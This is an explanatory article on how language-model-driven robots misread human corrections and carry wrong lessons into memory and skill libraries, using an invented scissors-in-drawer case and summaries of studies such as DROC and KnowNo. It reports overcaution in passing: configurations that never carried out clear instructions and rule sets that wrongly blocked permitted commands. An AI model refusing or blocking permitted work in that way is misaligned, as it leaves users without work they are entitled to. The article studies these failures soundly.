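# Misread human corrections in robot memory and skill libraries: how they persist, spread and can be withdrawn

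## How a robot turns a correction into lasting knowledge

Some robots use a large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants, to turn spoken or typed instructions into a plan. When the plan goes wrong, the person can correct it in ordinary language, such as "not that one" or "a bit lower". Several recent systems also store the correction as a written rule, program code or a change to the trained network that moves the arm, so that the person doesn't have to repeat it.

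A correction here is anything a person says to a robot, during or after a task, to change what it does. Its intended meaning is what the person wanted the robot to do or learn, now and later. The interpreter is the language model that turns the person's words into a plan change, a rule, code or training data, and it can get this meaning wrong. The damage ends with the task if the robot keeps nothing, but a robot with a memory may carry the wrong meaning into tasks the person never had in mind.

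### From an instruction to a movement

Take the instruction "put the scissors in the top drawer". No motor command corresponds to that sentence, so the language model first splits it into subtasks, short steps that the robot can carry out one at a time:

1. open the top drawer
2. pick up the scissors
3. place the scissors in the drawer
4. close the drawer

For each subtask the robot calls a skill, a small program with a few settings. For example, the skill `grasp(pose)` in *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (Christie, Dai and colleagues, 2026) moves the gripper to a given position and orientation and then closes it. The planner in *ADM-Planner* (2026), built for mobile robots with arms, gives a language model the goal, the robot's position, the object in its gripper and a list of available skills. The model can only pick skills from this list, and it returns them as an ordered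 sequence such as navigate, approach, grasp, navigate, deliver. If the robot already holds the object, the model leaves out the pickup steps.

A robot's policy maps what it observes to what it does. The policy can be a program, which the language model may write on the spot, or a neural network trained on recorded movements. A vision-language-action model is one such network. It takes camera images and a short instruction and returns a short run of arm movements. *CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a planner on top of such a model without retraining it. The planner gives the model one subtask at a time, and a checking module compares recent camera images with the scene at the start of the subtask. The plan moves forward if the subtask succeeded, and a recovery routine starts if it failed.

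Zha, Cui and colleagues (2023) note in *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* that plans and skills both fail often enough that a person has to watch, and that the person usually spots an error only once the arm is moving. The person's correction can give the robot a new goal, a new constraint (avoid this object) or a hint for the planner (go through this point), as Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues describe in *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback*. Their system translates each sentence into a change in the cost function, which a motion planner minimizes. On tasks where the original planner had failed, one or two such sentences brought success rates of 81% and 93%.

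Corrections are harder to interpret in the middle of a task because their meaning depends on what the robot has just done. In *Context-Aware Language Understanding in Human-Robot Dialogue with LLMs*, Stoyanchev, Farag and colleagues (2026) collected 484 utterances to a virtual household robot, some of which interrupted a running plan. In one exchange, the robot has picked up an egg and is about to set it on the counter when the user types "actually take it to the pot". The interpreter correctly identifies the egg and the pot, but its new plan starts with picking up the egg, which the robot is already holding. Across all utterances, the language model gpt-5-mini produced exactly the right action sequence 67% of the time and the openly available Qwen3 59%. The measure is strict (choosing the wrong one of two potatoes counts as a failure), but both models had trouble with utterances issued during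 a plan.

### Why designers keep corrections, and where

When a correction alters only the current plan, the person has to repeat it next time. A language model's prompt has limited length, so older parts of a conversation, including corrections, can drop out of it. A trained network makes the same error again if nobody retrains it. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how systems usually use a correction once and discard it, so people correct similar failures session after session.

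Chen and colleagues' system stores each correction as a short rule or code pattern. To measure how much this reduces later corrections, they had six participants work with a real robot arm on two related tasks, standing a cup upright on a table and standing a box upright on a shelf. The robot needed an average of 4.67 corrections per trial with an empty library and 0.83 with a library filled during the same participant's previous session. With the filled library, three participants didn't have to correct anything. When no corrections were allowed on the box task, the robot failed for all six participants without the stored skills and succeeded for four with them. The sample is small, but the reduction in corrections is large, and it is the reason to build such a memory.

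Chen and colleagues' system loads every stored skill into the prompt before the language model writes a new program, so a wrong rule would reach the model as reliably as a correct one. They did not test that case, and they leave the effect of correction quality on the resulting policy to future work.

Whatever a system keeps from a correction is an entry, and there are three places for it:

- A text store is a database of written entries, such as the rules and preferences that Zha and colleagues extract, which the robot looks up and puts into the language model's prompt.
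- A skill library is a collection of reusable programs or code templates for movements, which Christie and colleagues build up from the corrections of several users.
- Policy weights are the numbers inside a trained network, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction*, adjust by retraining on actions that a language model has chosen to fit the correction.

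Real systems mix these forms. Chen and colleagues keep written rules and code in one library, and *CarryOn* stores user preferences as text alongside a library of recovery skills. The form matters to anyone who later has to repair the memory, because a person can read a sentence and, with more effort, a program, but cannot find the remark about the scissors by reading a file of weights.

Each entry also has a scope, meaning the tasks, objects, users and period the robot applies it to. Sometimes the entry states this scope, but more often it follows from how somebody phrased the rule or which requests cause the robot to look it up. Wang, Liu and colleagues address the period in *CarryOn* by instructing the planner to store lasting preferences and leave temporary requests in the current conversation. A background process later reviews the dialogue by the same criterion. Once the preference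 is stored, a vegetarian user can say "Serve me food" and get a carrot without mentioning meat. If the user takes a preference back, the system replaces or deletes the entry. This approach depends on a language model distinguishing lasting preferences from temporary requests.

### The scissors and the full drawer

An invented case shows how that judgement can fail. A household robot holds a pair of scissors above the open top drawer. The user says, "No, not in there," because the drawer is full today. The robot puts the scissors in the bottom drawer, the user is satisfied, and the conversation ends. The robot then stores the entry "the user does not want scissors in the top drawer".

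The user meant something narrower, roughly "that drawer has no room, so use another one for now". A careful interpreter might have stored nothing, or a rule about full drawers. Zha and colleagues tested a real robot on this same chore, and their system can store constraints such as "the scissors cannot be put in a full drawer", which would have been a sound reading here. The entry in the invented case instead turns a fact about one drawer on one day into a preference about scissors with no end date.

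This is a misreading, an interpretation of a correction that differs from its intended meaning. With the egg, the mistake showed up in the very next plan, and the user could fix it immediately. But a misreading can still repair the current task. With the scissors, the change of plan was right and only the stored reason was wrong, so the user saw nothing further to object to. The rule in *CarryOn* about temporary requests would help only if the language model classed the remark as temporary. "No, not in there" doesn't make clear whether it is, because it rejects a place without naming another or giving a reason.

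### Misread, mistaken, outdated and ignored corrections

If the same robot puts something in the wrong place a month later, it may have misread a correction. Three other faults can look much the same to an observer, but they need different repairs.

Even a correction that the robot understands perfectly may be wrong. For example, a user may say that the top drawer is full when it is empty. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Yield*, point out that people misremember where things are or name the wrong container, yet most work on robot correction assumes the person is right. They used a text-only household simulation with scripted speakers to test an agent that can accept a claim, reject it, go and look, or ask the speaker. In one run, the agent is told that a saltshaker is in a certain cabinet. It opens the cabinet, finds a glass bottle and a plate instead, and rejects the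 claim.

Cheng and colleagues give the agent each claim in a fixed, already interpreted form, so misreading cannot occur in their benchmark. It isolates the question of whether a correction is true and does not test whether the agent has understood it. Their remedy of looking to check would also not carry over neatly to the scissors. Opening a cabinet settles where a saltshaker is. Finding the top drawer full would be a useful hint, but it would not establish what the user wants next week.

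An outdated entry was right when the robot stored it. For example, "the top drawer is full" is correct until the user clears the drawer out. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (Wang and Srivastava, 2026) studied this kind of change in simulated homes, where the robot's notes came from its own observations and not from corrections. In ten households, one resident falls ill on day 14 and stays home for ten days, which changes where that person's belongings usually are. On the first day of the illness, the share of searches for the moved belongings that began in the right room dropped to about a third, whichever type of memory the robot used. The share recovered during the illness, then fell about as far when the resident got better.

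The notes in that study also show how an entry can remain after it stops being true. A week after the recovery, the memories that wrote summaries held a total of 426 notes placing an object in a room it had moved to during the illness. Most of the notes gave a time of day or the word "always" as their condition, and none mentioned the illness. The scissors entry also omits the circumstance that made the correction sensible. Unlike the notes, it was already false when the robot wrote it. A robot that deletes old entries might eventually remove both kinds, but only the misread entry does harm from the start.

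A robot can also interpret and store a correction properly but fail to follow it. *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (2025) reports an experiment on this with a simulated robot, using records of earlier tasks in which the user had explained, for instance, which cup was a favourite. The prompt always included the right record. The language model GPT-4o completed 95.0% of the tasks when instructions spelled everything out, 85.1% when it had to draw on one record, and 63.9% when it needed two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 94.0% to 63.7% when it needed one record. A review of individual cases found that the agents tended to fall back on common sense about what a household would want, and sometimes neglected what this household had told them. Some failures occurred because extra records in the prompt confused the models, and both models date from 2024.

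The policy can fail to follow a correction even when the language model supervising it gives the right instruction. *RoboThink* (2026) describes an agent that supervises a trained robot policy. Once the policy had made three short runs of movement towards another task, giving it the corrected instruction led to the corrected task in only 7% of episodes. Making the robot retrace its movements before giving it the same instruction raised the figure to 91%. The policy had not learned to start the new task from the positions it had reached.

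The right repair depends on these differences. Rewriting a memory entry does not help if the robot ignores it, and checking the drawer again does not correct a stored preference that the user never had. One fault can also offset another, since a robot that uses its memory poorly will sometimes ignore a misread entry. If newer models follow stored preferences more faithfully, as designers want, they will presumably follow the wrong ones more faithfully too.

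In the invented household, the robot's mistaken sentence about the top drawer can reappear in later prompts, merge with other entries into skill code, and supply training labels for the policy. The robot's habit of using the bottom drawer can then look like new evidence for the rule. Correcting the error means tracing a misplaced pair of scissors back to the words "No, not in there", then withdrawing the sentence and everything the robot has built on it.

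## How a correction is misread, and what can be checked before it is stored

The interpreter makes several decisions when it turns a correction such as "No, not in there" into a stored rule, and it can get each of them wrong. Zha and colleagues separate these decisions in their system, DROC, which must handle corrections about anything from the order of steps in a plan to a gripper that misses a handle. DROC's correction handler, a set of prompts to a language model (GPT-4 in their experiments), determines how to respond.

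### Four decisions about one remark

The handler first decides whether the correction concerns the plan or the movement. "You should open the drawer first" concerns the plan, so the handler sends it to the planner along with the original plan and the current step. "Move a little bit to the right" concerns the movement, so it goes to the component that writes code for the arm. If the handler took "No, not in there" as a remark about the movement, the robot would shift its gripper and try another spot in the same drawer, and the user would object at once. The opposite error can go unnoticed. If a robot is setting a cup on a shelf and the user says "too high", meaning that the gripper lets go too early, a planner that receives this as a constraint may pick a lower shelf. The cup lands safely, and a user who doesn't care which shelf it is on has no reason to complain.

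A movement correction may also depend on what came before. To act on "a bit more", the robot has to know which way it just moved. Zha and colleagues found that the relevant part is hard to pick out of the full history, so the handler first gives the language model only the correction and has it choose which piece of history is needed. They announce four categories but list three: the last interaction, the initial interaction, and no dependence. In their examples, "Keep going" depends on the last interaction, "Now you can continue" on the initial one, and "Move right a little bit" on neither. The first two phrases mean nearly the same thing in everyday speech. A user might stop a robot while it is pulling a drawer open, have it shift its grip to the right, and then say "OK, carry on". If the handler picks the last interaction, the arm keeps sliding to the right when it should go back to pulling.

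The handler next prompts the model to decide whether a direction such as "forward" is relative to the room or to the object. According to Zha and colleagues, people tend to mean the object, so "move forward a bit" while the robot is opening a drawer means towards the drawer. The model receives some geometry, such as the direction the drawer front faces. If it chooses the room's axes, the gripper may slide along the drawer front and miss the handle. Neither option covers the speaker's own point of view, although a person facing the robot across a table may say "left" and mean their own left.

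The last decision is how far to move, and "a little" means different distances on different systems. DROC scales "a little bit" to the size of the object involved. This can go wrong when there are two objects, because a small fraction of a drawer's width may be more than the whole width of the roll of tape going into it. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) use a language model to sort the person's phrase into "slightly", "more" or "much" and then pick a strength from the corresponding fixed range: 30–50%, 50–80% or 80–100% of the largest step the controller allows. They set these ranges after a few trials in simulation and note that the right values depend on the robot.

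Most of these errors show up immediately, because the arm goes the wrong way and the user speaks again. Zha and colleagues counted such corrections but did not report how often the handler chose wrongly. Three of the researchers also acted as the users, and people who know how a system works probably phrase their corrections in ways that suit it.

### Errors that remain after the repair

The errors that matter most for storage do not affect the current task. In one such error, the robot responds correctly to a correction but infers the wrong reason for it. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver who makes a semi-autonomous car slow down near a construction zone. The driver may want to be careful in general, be worried about the workers, or believe that a speed limit applies. The car should slow down in each case, but on a Sunday with nobody on the site,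 the right speed may depend on which reason the driver had.

Another error is to give a correction the wrong scope. Christie and colleagues' system tries to extract general advice from single remarks, so "you hit the table while you were moving" can become a rule to stay a safe height above the table. That rule works when the robot is carrying a cup, but not when it has to wipe the table.

Kwon and colleagues tested on a small scale what happens when one correction is applied to too many cases. A trained policy had to put a mug in a microwave and close the door, and it failed in 9 of 50 simulated episodes. They then replayed one correction ("forward a little, down a little", for a fifth of a second) in all 50. This turned 5 of the 9 failures into successes and 8 of the 41 successes into failures. They did not rerun the episodes without the correction for comparison, so chance may explain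 much of both numbers, but there was no overall gain. The same method worked well on a real arm whose policy kept missing its grasps after they had moved the arm's base. In each of two conditions with a familiar object, reusing one corrective sentence per run of ten trials raised successes from 10 of 30 to 30 of 30. One correction suited every trial in a run because the arm made much the same mistake each time.

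The interpreter can also mistake a temporary fact for a lasting preference. The test tasks of Zha and colleagues include both a preference, "User wants stationery in white drawer", and a temporary fact, "White shelf is full". The preference may hold for years, but the shelf is full only until someone removes a book. DROC keeps both for later tasks. The experiment ran the later task after the first, with no time for the shelf to empty in between.

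### Why a successful repair does not confirm the reading

When the user says "No, not in there" and the robot then uses the bottom drawer without further complaint, it is tempting to count this as confirmation that the robot understood. Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief, shows why it isn't. Take four readings of the remark:

1. The drawer is full today.
2. Scissors never go in this drawer.
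3. Nothing sharp goes in this drawer.
4. Just this once, use another drawer.

Let P(r) be the probability of reading r before the evidence (the prior), and let E be the evidence: the user said these words, the robot used the bottom drawer, and the user was satisfied. The probability of the reading after the evidence (the posterior) is

P(r | E) = P(E | r) × P(r) / [sum over all readings s of P(E | s) × P(s)]

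Suppose the four readings have invented priors of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. A person who meant any of the four could say "No, not in there", and the bottom drawer would satisfy all of them. If the evidence has the same probability k under every reading, the posterior of reading 2 is 0.2k / (0.4k + 0.2k + 0.1k + 0.3k) = 0.2, which is its prior. The posteriors of the other three also equal their priors, and the same would be true for any other choice of priors.

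An interpreter that now stores "the user does not want scissors in the top drawer" relies entirely on the plausibility it assigned to that reading beforehand. With these numbers, it is wrong four times out of five, regardless of how smoothly the task ended.

The repair does rule out some readings of the correction. If the user had wanted the scissors left on the counter, they would have objected again to the bottom drawer. Success on the current task, which is what Sharma and colleagues' success rates measure, is evidence of which action the user wanted. Those rates do not measure whether the robot had the right reason or would apply the correction to the right tasks later.

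The four readings don't make the words exactly equally likely, so wording can help to tell them apart. A person looking at a full drawer will often mention that it is full, and a person with a rule about blades might say "never". Abi Nader and colleagues use this in their method, which multiplies the prior by the probability of the person's physical correction and the probability of the words. After a vague "Stay away!" near a puddle and a traffic cone, their language model marks both as possibly relevant and proposes a cautious change, while "Stay away from cones" leads to a large change for cones alone. On this approach, "No, not in there" should change the probabilities of the four readings only a little. A memory that keeps a single sentence can't record that the other three readings are still possible.

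A repair can succeed even when the content of the correction had no influence on its direction. *RoboThink* tested this by giving a trained policy feedback that described how its arm was drifting, and the policy's planned movement changed. The opposite feedback changed the movement in the same way, so the policy had reacted to the presence of a sentence and not to its content. Someone who tried only the accurate feedback could have concluded that the policy understood it.

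For the scissors, a contrasting task can do the same job. The readings lead to different predictions about whether the user would object to other placements:

| Reading | Scissors in the drawer once it has space | Knife in the drawer once it has space | Spoon in the drawer today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full today | No | No | Yes |
| Never scissors here | Yes | No | No |
| Nothing sharp here | Yes | Yes | No |
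| Another drawer, this once | No | No | No |

No two rows are the same, so the three tasks together would show which reading is correct. But the robot would have to risk doing something the user dislikes, and if the rule about sharp things is there to protect a small child, putting a knife in the drawer as a test would be unacceptable.

A stated reason takes much less effort. If the user says "No, it's full" instead of just "No", the two extra words almost settle which reading is right. The robot can also look, as the agent tested by Cheng and colleagues does when it doubts a claim. Suppose the drawer is certain to be full under the first reading and has a 20% chance of being full under the others. Finding it full raises the probability of the first reading from 0.4 to about 0.77 and lowers that of "never scissors here" from 0.2 to about 0.08. One look is therefore very informative, but it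 still leaves nearly a one in four chance that the user meant something else.

The timing of a correction may also help. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) starts from the idea that people correct a robot when they come to judge its behaviour as bad, so the timing can hint at their goal. For example, someone who never wants scissors in the top drawer might object as soon as the robot reaches for that drawer, while someone who has just noticed that the drawer is full would object after it opens.

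All of this assumes that the true meaning is on the list. If the user is keeping the top drawer free for a guest, Bayes' rule would give that reading zero probability, because it only divides probability among the readings it starts with. The work on correction timing describes an earlier proposal for this problem, in which the robot gives a correction less weight if none of its hypotheses explains it well. That would not help here, because the four wrong readings explain the remark well.

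### How often interpreters misread

The closest published figure is 67%, the better model's score in the test by Stoyanchev and colleagues. That score covers new instructions as well as corrections, and it is based on the robot's next actions, not on what the robot should remember.

In tests, models rarely declined an ambiguous instruction or asked for clarification. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) paired photographs of indoor scenes with 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out, such as "Move the wooden block to the edge of the table" when there are several blocks. It tested six models on these, including GPT-5.4 and a Google model built for robots. The best of the six, Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined to act or asked for clarification on 39.0% of the instructions, and the robot model did so on 16.5%. When the instruction fitted more than one object,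 the six models did so on an average of 2.6% of instructions.

A model that guesses instead of asking can still be right, as it would be half the time when choosing between two blocks. GPT-5.4's errors suggest what would end up in a memory. In 964 cases it picked one of several possible targets. In another 110 it treated a personal preference, such as which object is someone's "favorite", as something visible in the picture. More reasoning effort made the GPT-5.4 models less likely to hold back, perhaps because they found more ways to make a plausible plan. No robot moved in these tests, and the models had no earlier conversation to draw on.

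Trained policies misread instructions for other reasons. Kwon and colleagues tested two vision-language-action models on 74 simulated household instructions that were not in their training data, and classified each instruction that failed at least once by the cause of failure. Misunderstanding the task was the most common cause, accounting for 47% of the failing instructions for one model and 50% for the other. In a typical case, the policy was told to take "the middle bowl", meaning the middle of the row on the table, and took the one in the middle of the camera image. This is the reference-frame error from DROC's list, but it occurs in the original instruction rather than in a correction. One person did all the labelling, and the percentages cover only failing instructions, so they do not measure the chance that a policy misreads a given sentence.

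Three years ago, robots that relied on a language model's unaided guesses were often wrong when tasks were ambiguous. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) gave real robots deliberately ambiguous tasks and used Google's language model PaLM 2. When the robot always acted on the model's first choice, the plan was right 41% of the time for sorting food on a table and 62% of the time for chores in an office kitchen.

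None of these studies compares what the robot stored from a correction with speakers' own accounts of what they wanted it to learn. We therefore don't know how often robots store the wrong lesson, which is the error rate that matters most for a memory. Related error rates are high enough to justify checking corrections before storing them, and there are three main ways to do so.

### Asking when the interpreter is uncertain

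A robot could ask about everything, but then the person might as well do the chore. Ren and colleagues devised a rule for asking only when necessary, called KnowNo, which uses a statistical method known as conformal prediction. It works as follows:

1. The language model proposes four possible next steps. The system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability.
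2. The designers collect N example situations and label the correct option in each. An example's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option, so a high score means that the model was badly wrong.
3. They choose an acceptable failure rate ε and sort the scores. The cutoff q is the score in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. With 400 examples and ε = 0.15, this is the 341st smallest score.
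4. In a new situation the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. If one option remains, it acts. If several remain, it asks the person to choose.

The remaining options then include the correct one with probability at least 1 − ε. This guarantee averages over both the choice of examples and new situations. To reuse one fixed set of examples, Ren and colleagues make the cutoff somewhat stricter. With probability 1 − δ over the draw of the examples, the robot then completes at least a fraction 1 − ε of new tasks from the same distribution. They use 400 examples and δ = 0.01. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, because a worse model leaves more options open and the robot asks for help more often. In their kitchen tasks, the robot needed help 86% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 67% with PaLM 2.

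The guarantee holds only under certain conditions. New situations must come from the same distribution as the examples, which is doubtful when a robot moves to another home. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) notes that the guarantee does not hold when the domain changes. The person must also answer faithfully, the text given to the model must describe the objects correctly, and the arm must succeed at what the planner chooses. In the kitchen, the plan was right 87% of the time, above the target of 85%, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee is also an average, so the robot could get a rare kind of remark wrong every time and the guarantee would still hold.

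Labelling the examples took between 1.5 and 4 hours. The larger burden is on the user, who has to answer the robot's requests for help. In a food-sorting task where the robot knew only some of the person's preferences and the target was 75%, it asked for help at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials.

KnowNo has a more basic gap for stored corrections, because the robot asks only when the next step is uncertain. All four readings of "No, not in there" lead to the same next step, the bottom drawer. If the model is confident of that step, only one option remains and the robot doesn't ask, which is correct by KnowNo's standard. To protect the memory, the options would have to be the four readings, and somebody would have to label several hundred corrections with what the speakers meant. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) provides similar data for instructions.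 It contains 1,000 ambiguous kitchen tasks, each with an unambiguous version, the user's intention and a clarifying question. The unambiguous versions show whether a robot also asks unnecessarily.

Yeke and colleagues found a simpler way to make the models more cautious. They told the models in the prompt that holding back was allowed and added some examples, which raised the rate of cautious responses from 18.2% to 93.6% for the robot model and from 15.4% to 88.6% for GPT-5.4 Mini. But every instruction in their benchmark calls for caution, so a model that never did anything would score 100%. The benchmark therefore does not measure how many needless questions a household would be asked.

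Derner assigns a penalty of 1 to a needless question and 5 to acting on an ambiguous instruction, and has the robot choose between acting, asking and refusing accordingly. Putting the same question to a model ten times and counting the votes gave a very coarse measure of uncertainty, because the votes were often unanimous. In two of six model configurations, a system that relied on these votes never carried out a clear instruction. Combining the votes with separate scores for ambiguity, feasibility and risk fixed this. On household instructions, the combined method had an average penalty of 0.28 per decision, against 0.57 to 0.83 for simpler methods, but each decision took eleven calls to the model where a direct prompt takes one. The tests were text-only and used three small models. In the scissors case too, ten identical readings of "No, not in there" may only reflect the model's prior.

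### Reading the rule back to the user

The robot can also state what it is about to store and ask the user to confirm it: "I'll remember that you don't want scissors in the top drawer. Is that right?" This gives the user the first chance to notice the misreading. Because the robot asks even when the interpreter is confident, the check can catch confident mistakes.

Asking the user to confirm a correction works only if the question includes the scope. A busy user will say yes to "You want the scissors in the bottom drawer" because it is true today, even if they meant it only while the top drawer is full. "Should I keep using the bottom drawer after you've cleared out the top one?" is better because it describes a task where the possible readings lead to different actions. This lets the robot ask about the contrasting task from the table without putting anything in the wrong place.

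Read-back adds one exchange for each proposed entry. For participants who started with an empty library in Chen and colleagues' experiment, that would have meant four or five extra questions per trial. The robot could save these questions for the end of the task, but the person may have left the room by then. Read-back also suits some entries better than others, because a user can judge a sentence about drawers but can hardly judge a three-centimetre change in a gripper setting. The interpreter could also misread the user's answer. KnowNo reduces this risk by letting the person choose from a list.

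DROC has no read-back step. Its language model summarizes the interaction and saves the result. The system of Christie and colleagues also paraphrases and stores corrections automatically. It is still unknown how many wrong entries a read-back would catch, or how often people would approve a wrong one, but a fairly simple user study could measure both.

### Waiting for a repeated pattern

A robot can store a correction as a provisional note and turn it into a rule only when similar corrections accumulate. The nearest test of this idea is the memory in *Learning Safe Robot Planning from Unsafe Experiences* (Zhao, Du and An, 2026), built to stop a language model from giving a robot dangerous commands. It saves each violation, such as pushing a vase that then broke, with the command, the scene, the harm and the time. Recurring patterns become general rules, such as blocking pushes when the object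 is fragile. Over 200 interactions, 78 saved episodes turned into 12 rules.

In preliminary experiments, according to the abstract, the safety rate was 94% with the memory and 52% without it, and 97% of tasks still succeeded with the memory. The experiments covered 50 scenarios with a wheeled Jackal robot, and the memory started with ten violations. A fixed set of safety rules, a fairer comparison than no protection, reached a safety rate of 78% and wrongly blocked 11% of commands, while the memory wrongly blocked 3%.

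These numbers don't show that waiting for repetition works. The system can block a command after one similar violation, before any pattern has formed, and Zhao and colleagues do not report how well the general rules perform without the individual episodes. The system also learns from harm, not from human corrections. A broken vase is fairly clear evidence that pushing it was a mistake, but a user's satisfaction doesn't show which of the four readings of the scissors remark is right.

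Bayes' rule also shows when repetition helps. Suppose the top drawer stays full for three weeks and the user says "No, not in there" three times in that period. Every reading that treats the problem as lasting predicts all three remarks, and so does "full today", because the drawer is full each time. Only "just this once" becomes less likely. The three remarks therefore cannot distinguish a rule about scissors from a full drawer. One occasion when the drawer has space and the user lets the scissors go in would distinguish them better than all three remarks. Waiting is useful to the extent that circumstances change in the meantime and the robot records them.

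While the robot waits for more examples before storing a rule, the user has to keep repeating the correction, which the memory was supposed to prevent. This is a nuisance with drawers, but with fragile objects a second example means a second broken vase. A designer therefore has good reason to let the robot store a rule after the first correction, though the robot must then infer the rule's scope from a single case.

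## Storing a correction as text and finding it again

Suppose the interpreter has settled on a reading of "No, not in there" after hearing it once. The robot then has to store that reading so that it can be retrieved in a later task. The usual method for doing this with text goes back to DROC, which Zha and colleagues built around GPT-4 in 2023. DROC condenses each interaction into short reusable items and retrieves the ones that look relevant when a new task begins.

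### What DROC writes down

Distillation happens at the end of each skill or plan. GPT-4 receives the name of the task and a log with the plan, the current step, the code that ran, each correction and the robot's response to it. The prompt has the model first work out which kinds of knowledge could help with similar tasks, and then find their values in the log. If the robot needed help to open a drawer, the output might contain:

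- task-related knowledge: where to grip the handle and how far to pull
- variables to save: the corrected grip position and pull distance
- modified code or plan: the version that finally worked
- updated object state: "top drawer (open)"

DROC saves all this in a dictionary under the name of the task, such as "open the top drawer". For plans, a separate prompt distills knowledge into sentences, which can be about the task ("the scissors cannot be put in a full drawer"), the robot ("the robot can only grasp one thing at a time") or the user's preferences. When a correction clarifies which object an ambiguous phrase meant, DROC also saves that object's label as a constraint.

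GPT-4 can only distil what is in the log. In the scissors case, the log would hold the user's four words and the robot's switch to the bottom drawer, but not how full the top drawer was. Zha and colleagues considered having a vision-language model describe the scene, but the openly available models of the time were too sensitive to camera angle and object position. DROC therefore starts with every object state set to "N/A", and GPT-4 fills them in from what happened during the task. GPT-4 would record the top drawer as full only if somebody had mentioned it or GPT-4 had guessed it.

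### How an entry comes back

When a new task arrives, GPT-4 first picks every stored task whose description is similar in meaning. This often leaves several candidates. A robot that has to open a drawer may have opened others before, some with knobs and some with horizontal handles, which need different grips. DROC therefore compares images as well. It uses DINOv2, a network that turns images of similar-looking objects into similar lists of numbers, and chooses the past task whose object is the closest match. If the instruction contains a visual word, as in "white drawer", DROC instead uses CLIP, a network that can compare words with images. The chosen entry then goes into the prompt for the planner or for the component that writes the code.

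The two filters limit the damage from some misreadings. A wrong pull distance saved for a drawer with a knob is unlikely to be retrieved when the robot faces a cupboard door. The filters help less with the scissors, because a closed drawer looks the same whether it is full or empty. Visual similarity is a good guide to how the robot should grip something, but it often doesn't show whether a person's reason for a correction still applies.

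Some entries bypass the filters. According to Zha and colleagues, robot constraints and user preferences apply across tasks and "can always be retrieved". That makes sense for a robot with one arm, or for a user who never drinks black coffee. But it means that an entry's label can matter as much as its wording. If GPT-4 files "no scissors in the top drawer" as a user preference instead of a constraint on one task, the sentence can enter the prompt for any task, not just similar ones.

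In one evaluation task, the robot received a correction while putting scissors in a drawer. It summarized the correction as "User wants stationery in white drawer" and then used it to clean a table. Generalizing from scissors to stationery was correct in this case because the experimenters had designed the test around it, but nothing in the procedure would have prevented the same generalization if the user had meant only the scissors.

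### What DROC's experiments measured

Zha and colleagues tested DROC on a Franka arm at a table. Five tasks concerned skills: opening a drawer, putting scissors in it, putting tape in it, hanging a cup on a rack and picking up objects. The robot did each task three times, with a different object or arrangement each time. Three of the paper's authors gave the corrections, with one person correcting each task throughout for consistency. In the first round, DROC needed less than half as many corrections as Code as Policies, a method in which a language model writes the robot's code and treats every correction as a new instruction. After two rounds, DROC needed few or none.

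Seven further scenarios concerned plans. In each, the robot received corrections on a training task and then attempted a related test task, with three trials per scenario. The comparison system handled corrections in the same way but distilled nothing, and simply retrieved its saved plans. The average number of corrections on the test tasks was:

| What the robot had to carry over | Without distillation | DROC |
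|---|---|---|
| Common sense about the task | 1.5 | 0 |
| Facts about the scene | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| What the user prefers | 1 | 0.5 |
| Which plans are feasible | 1.33 | 0.67 |

There were only 21 trials (three in each of seven scenarios), so the exact ratios don't mean much, but the direction is the same in all four rows. Lessons stored as distilled text do transfer from one task to another.

DROC's experiments don't show how often the planner would follow a wrong lesson or how soon a user would object, because nobody planted a false entry and the distilled knowledge applied to every test task. A retrieval method that reliably finds the right sentence for a related task would presumably find a wrong one just as reliably.

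The measure itself has a blind spot as well. DROC's stated goal is to reduce the average number of corrections per task,

J̄ = (J₁ + J₂ + … + J_N) / N,

where J_k is the number of corrections during task k and the person decides when the robot has got it right. A task that goes wrong without anyone speaking up adds zero. If the robot puts the scissors in the bottom drawer every day for a month, and the user doesn't notice or can't be bothered to complain, J̄ falls as if the robot had learned something.

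Few corrections can also mean that the robot learned little. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a grasp sometimes succeeded by luck on the first task, so nobody corrected it and the library gained no advice about grasping. When the robot attempted the second task using only the stored skills, it failed for two of the three participants who had given only one correction on the first task, and succeeded for all three who had given two or more. In a better test of a memory, users would write down beforehand what they want, and researchers would count every departure from it, whether or not the users object.

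### How many later tasks one wrong entry spoils

The damage from a misreading depends on how often the entry comes back, how often the robot obeys it and how often it is wrong when the robot does. The reach of a wrong entry is the expected number of later tasks that it spoils:

reach = sum over later tasks of P(retrieved) × P(followed) × P(rule wrong there)

The probability of following the rule is conditional on the robot having retrieved it. The last factor is the probability that following the rule goes against what the user wants in that task. A misread rule can be harmless in some tasks; for example, "No scissors in the top drawer" gives the right result whenever the drawer is full.

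In an invented version of the scissors example, the household will ask the robot to put the scissors away 10 more times, the drawer has room three times out of four, and the planner follows 90% of the rules in its prompt. If DROC files the entry under its task and finds it 80% of the time, the reach is 5.4 tasks. If GPT-4 instead files it as a general preference, the entry is always in the prompt and also bears on jobs such as clearing the desk or tidying up after wrapping a present, which makes 30 tasks in all.

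| Filed as | Later tasks | P(retrieved) | P(followed) | P(wrong there) | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint on one task | 10 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 5.4 |
| General preference | 30 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 20.25 |

Both rows have the same wording, and the difference in label alone makes the reach almost four times as large. Most of the increase comes from the larger number of tasks, and a little comes from more reliable retrieval.

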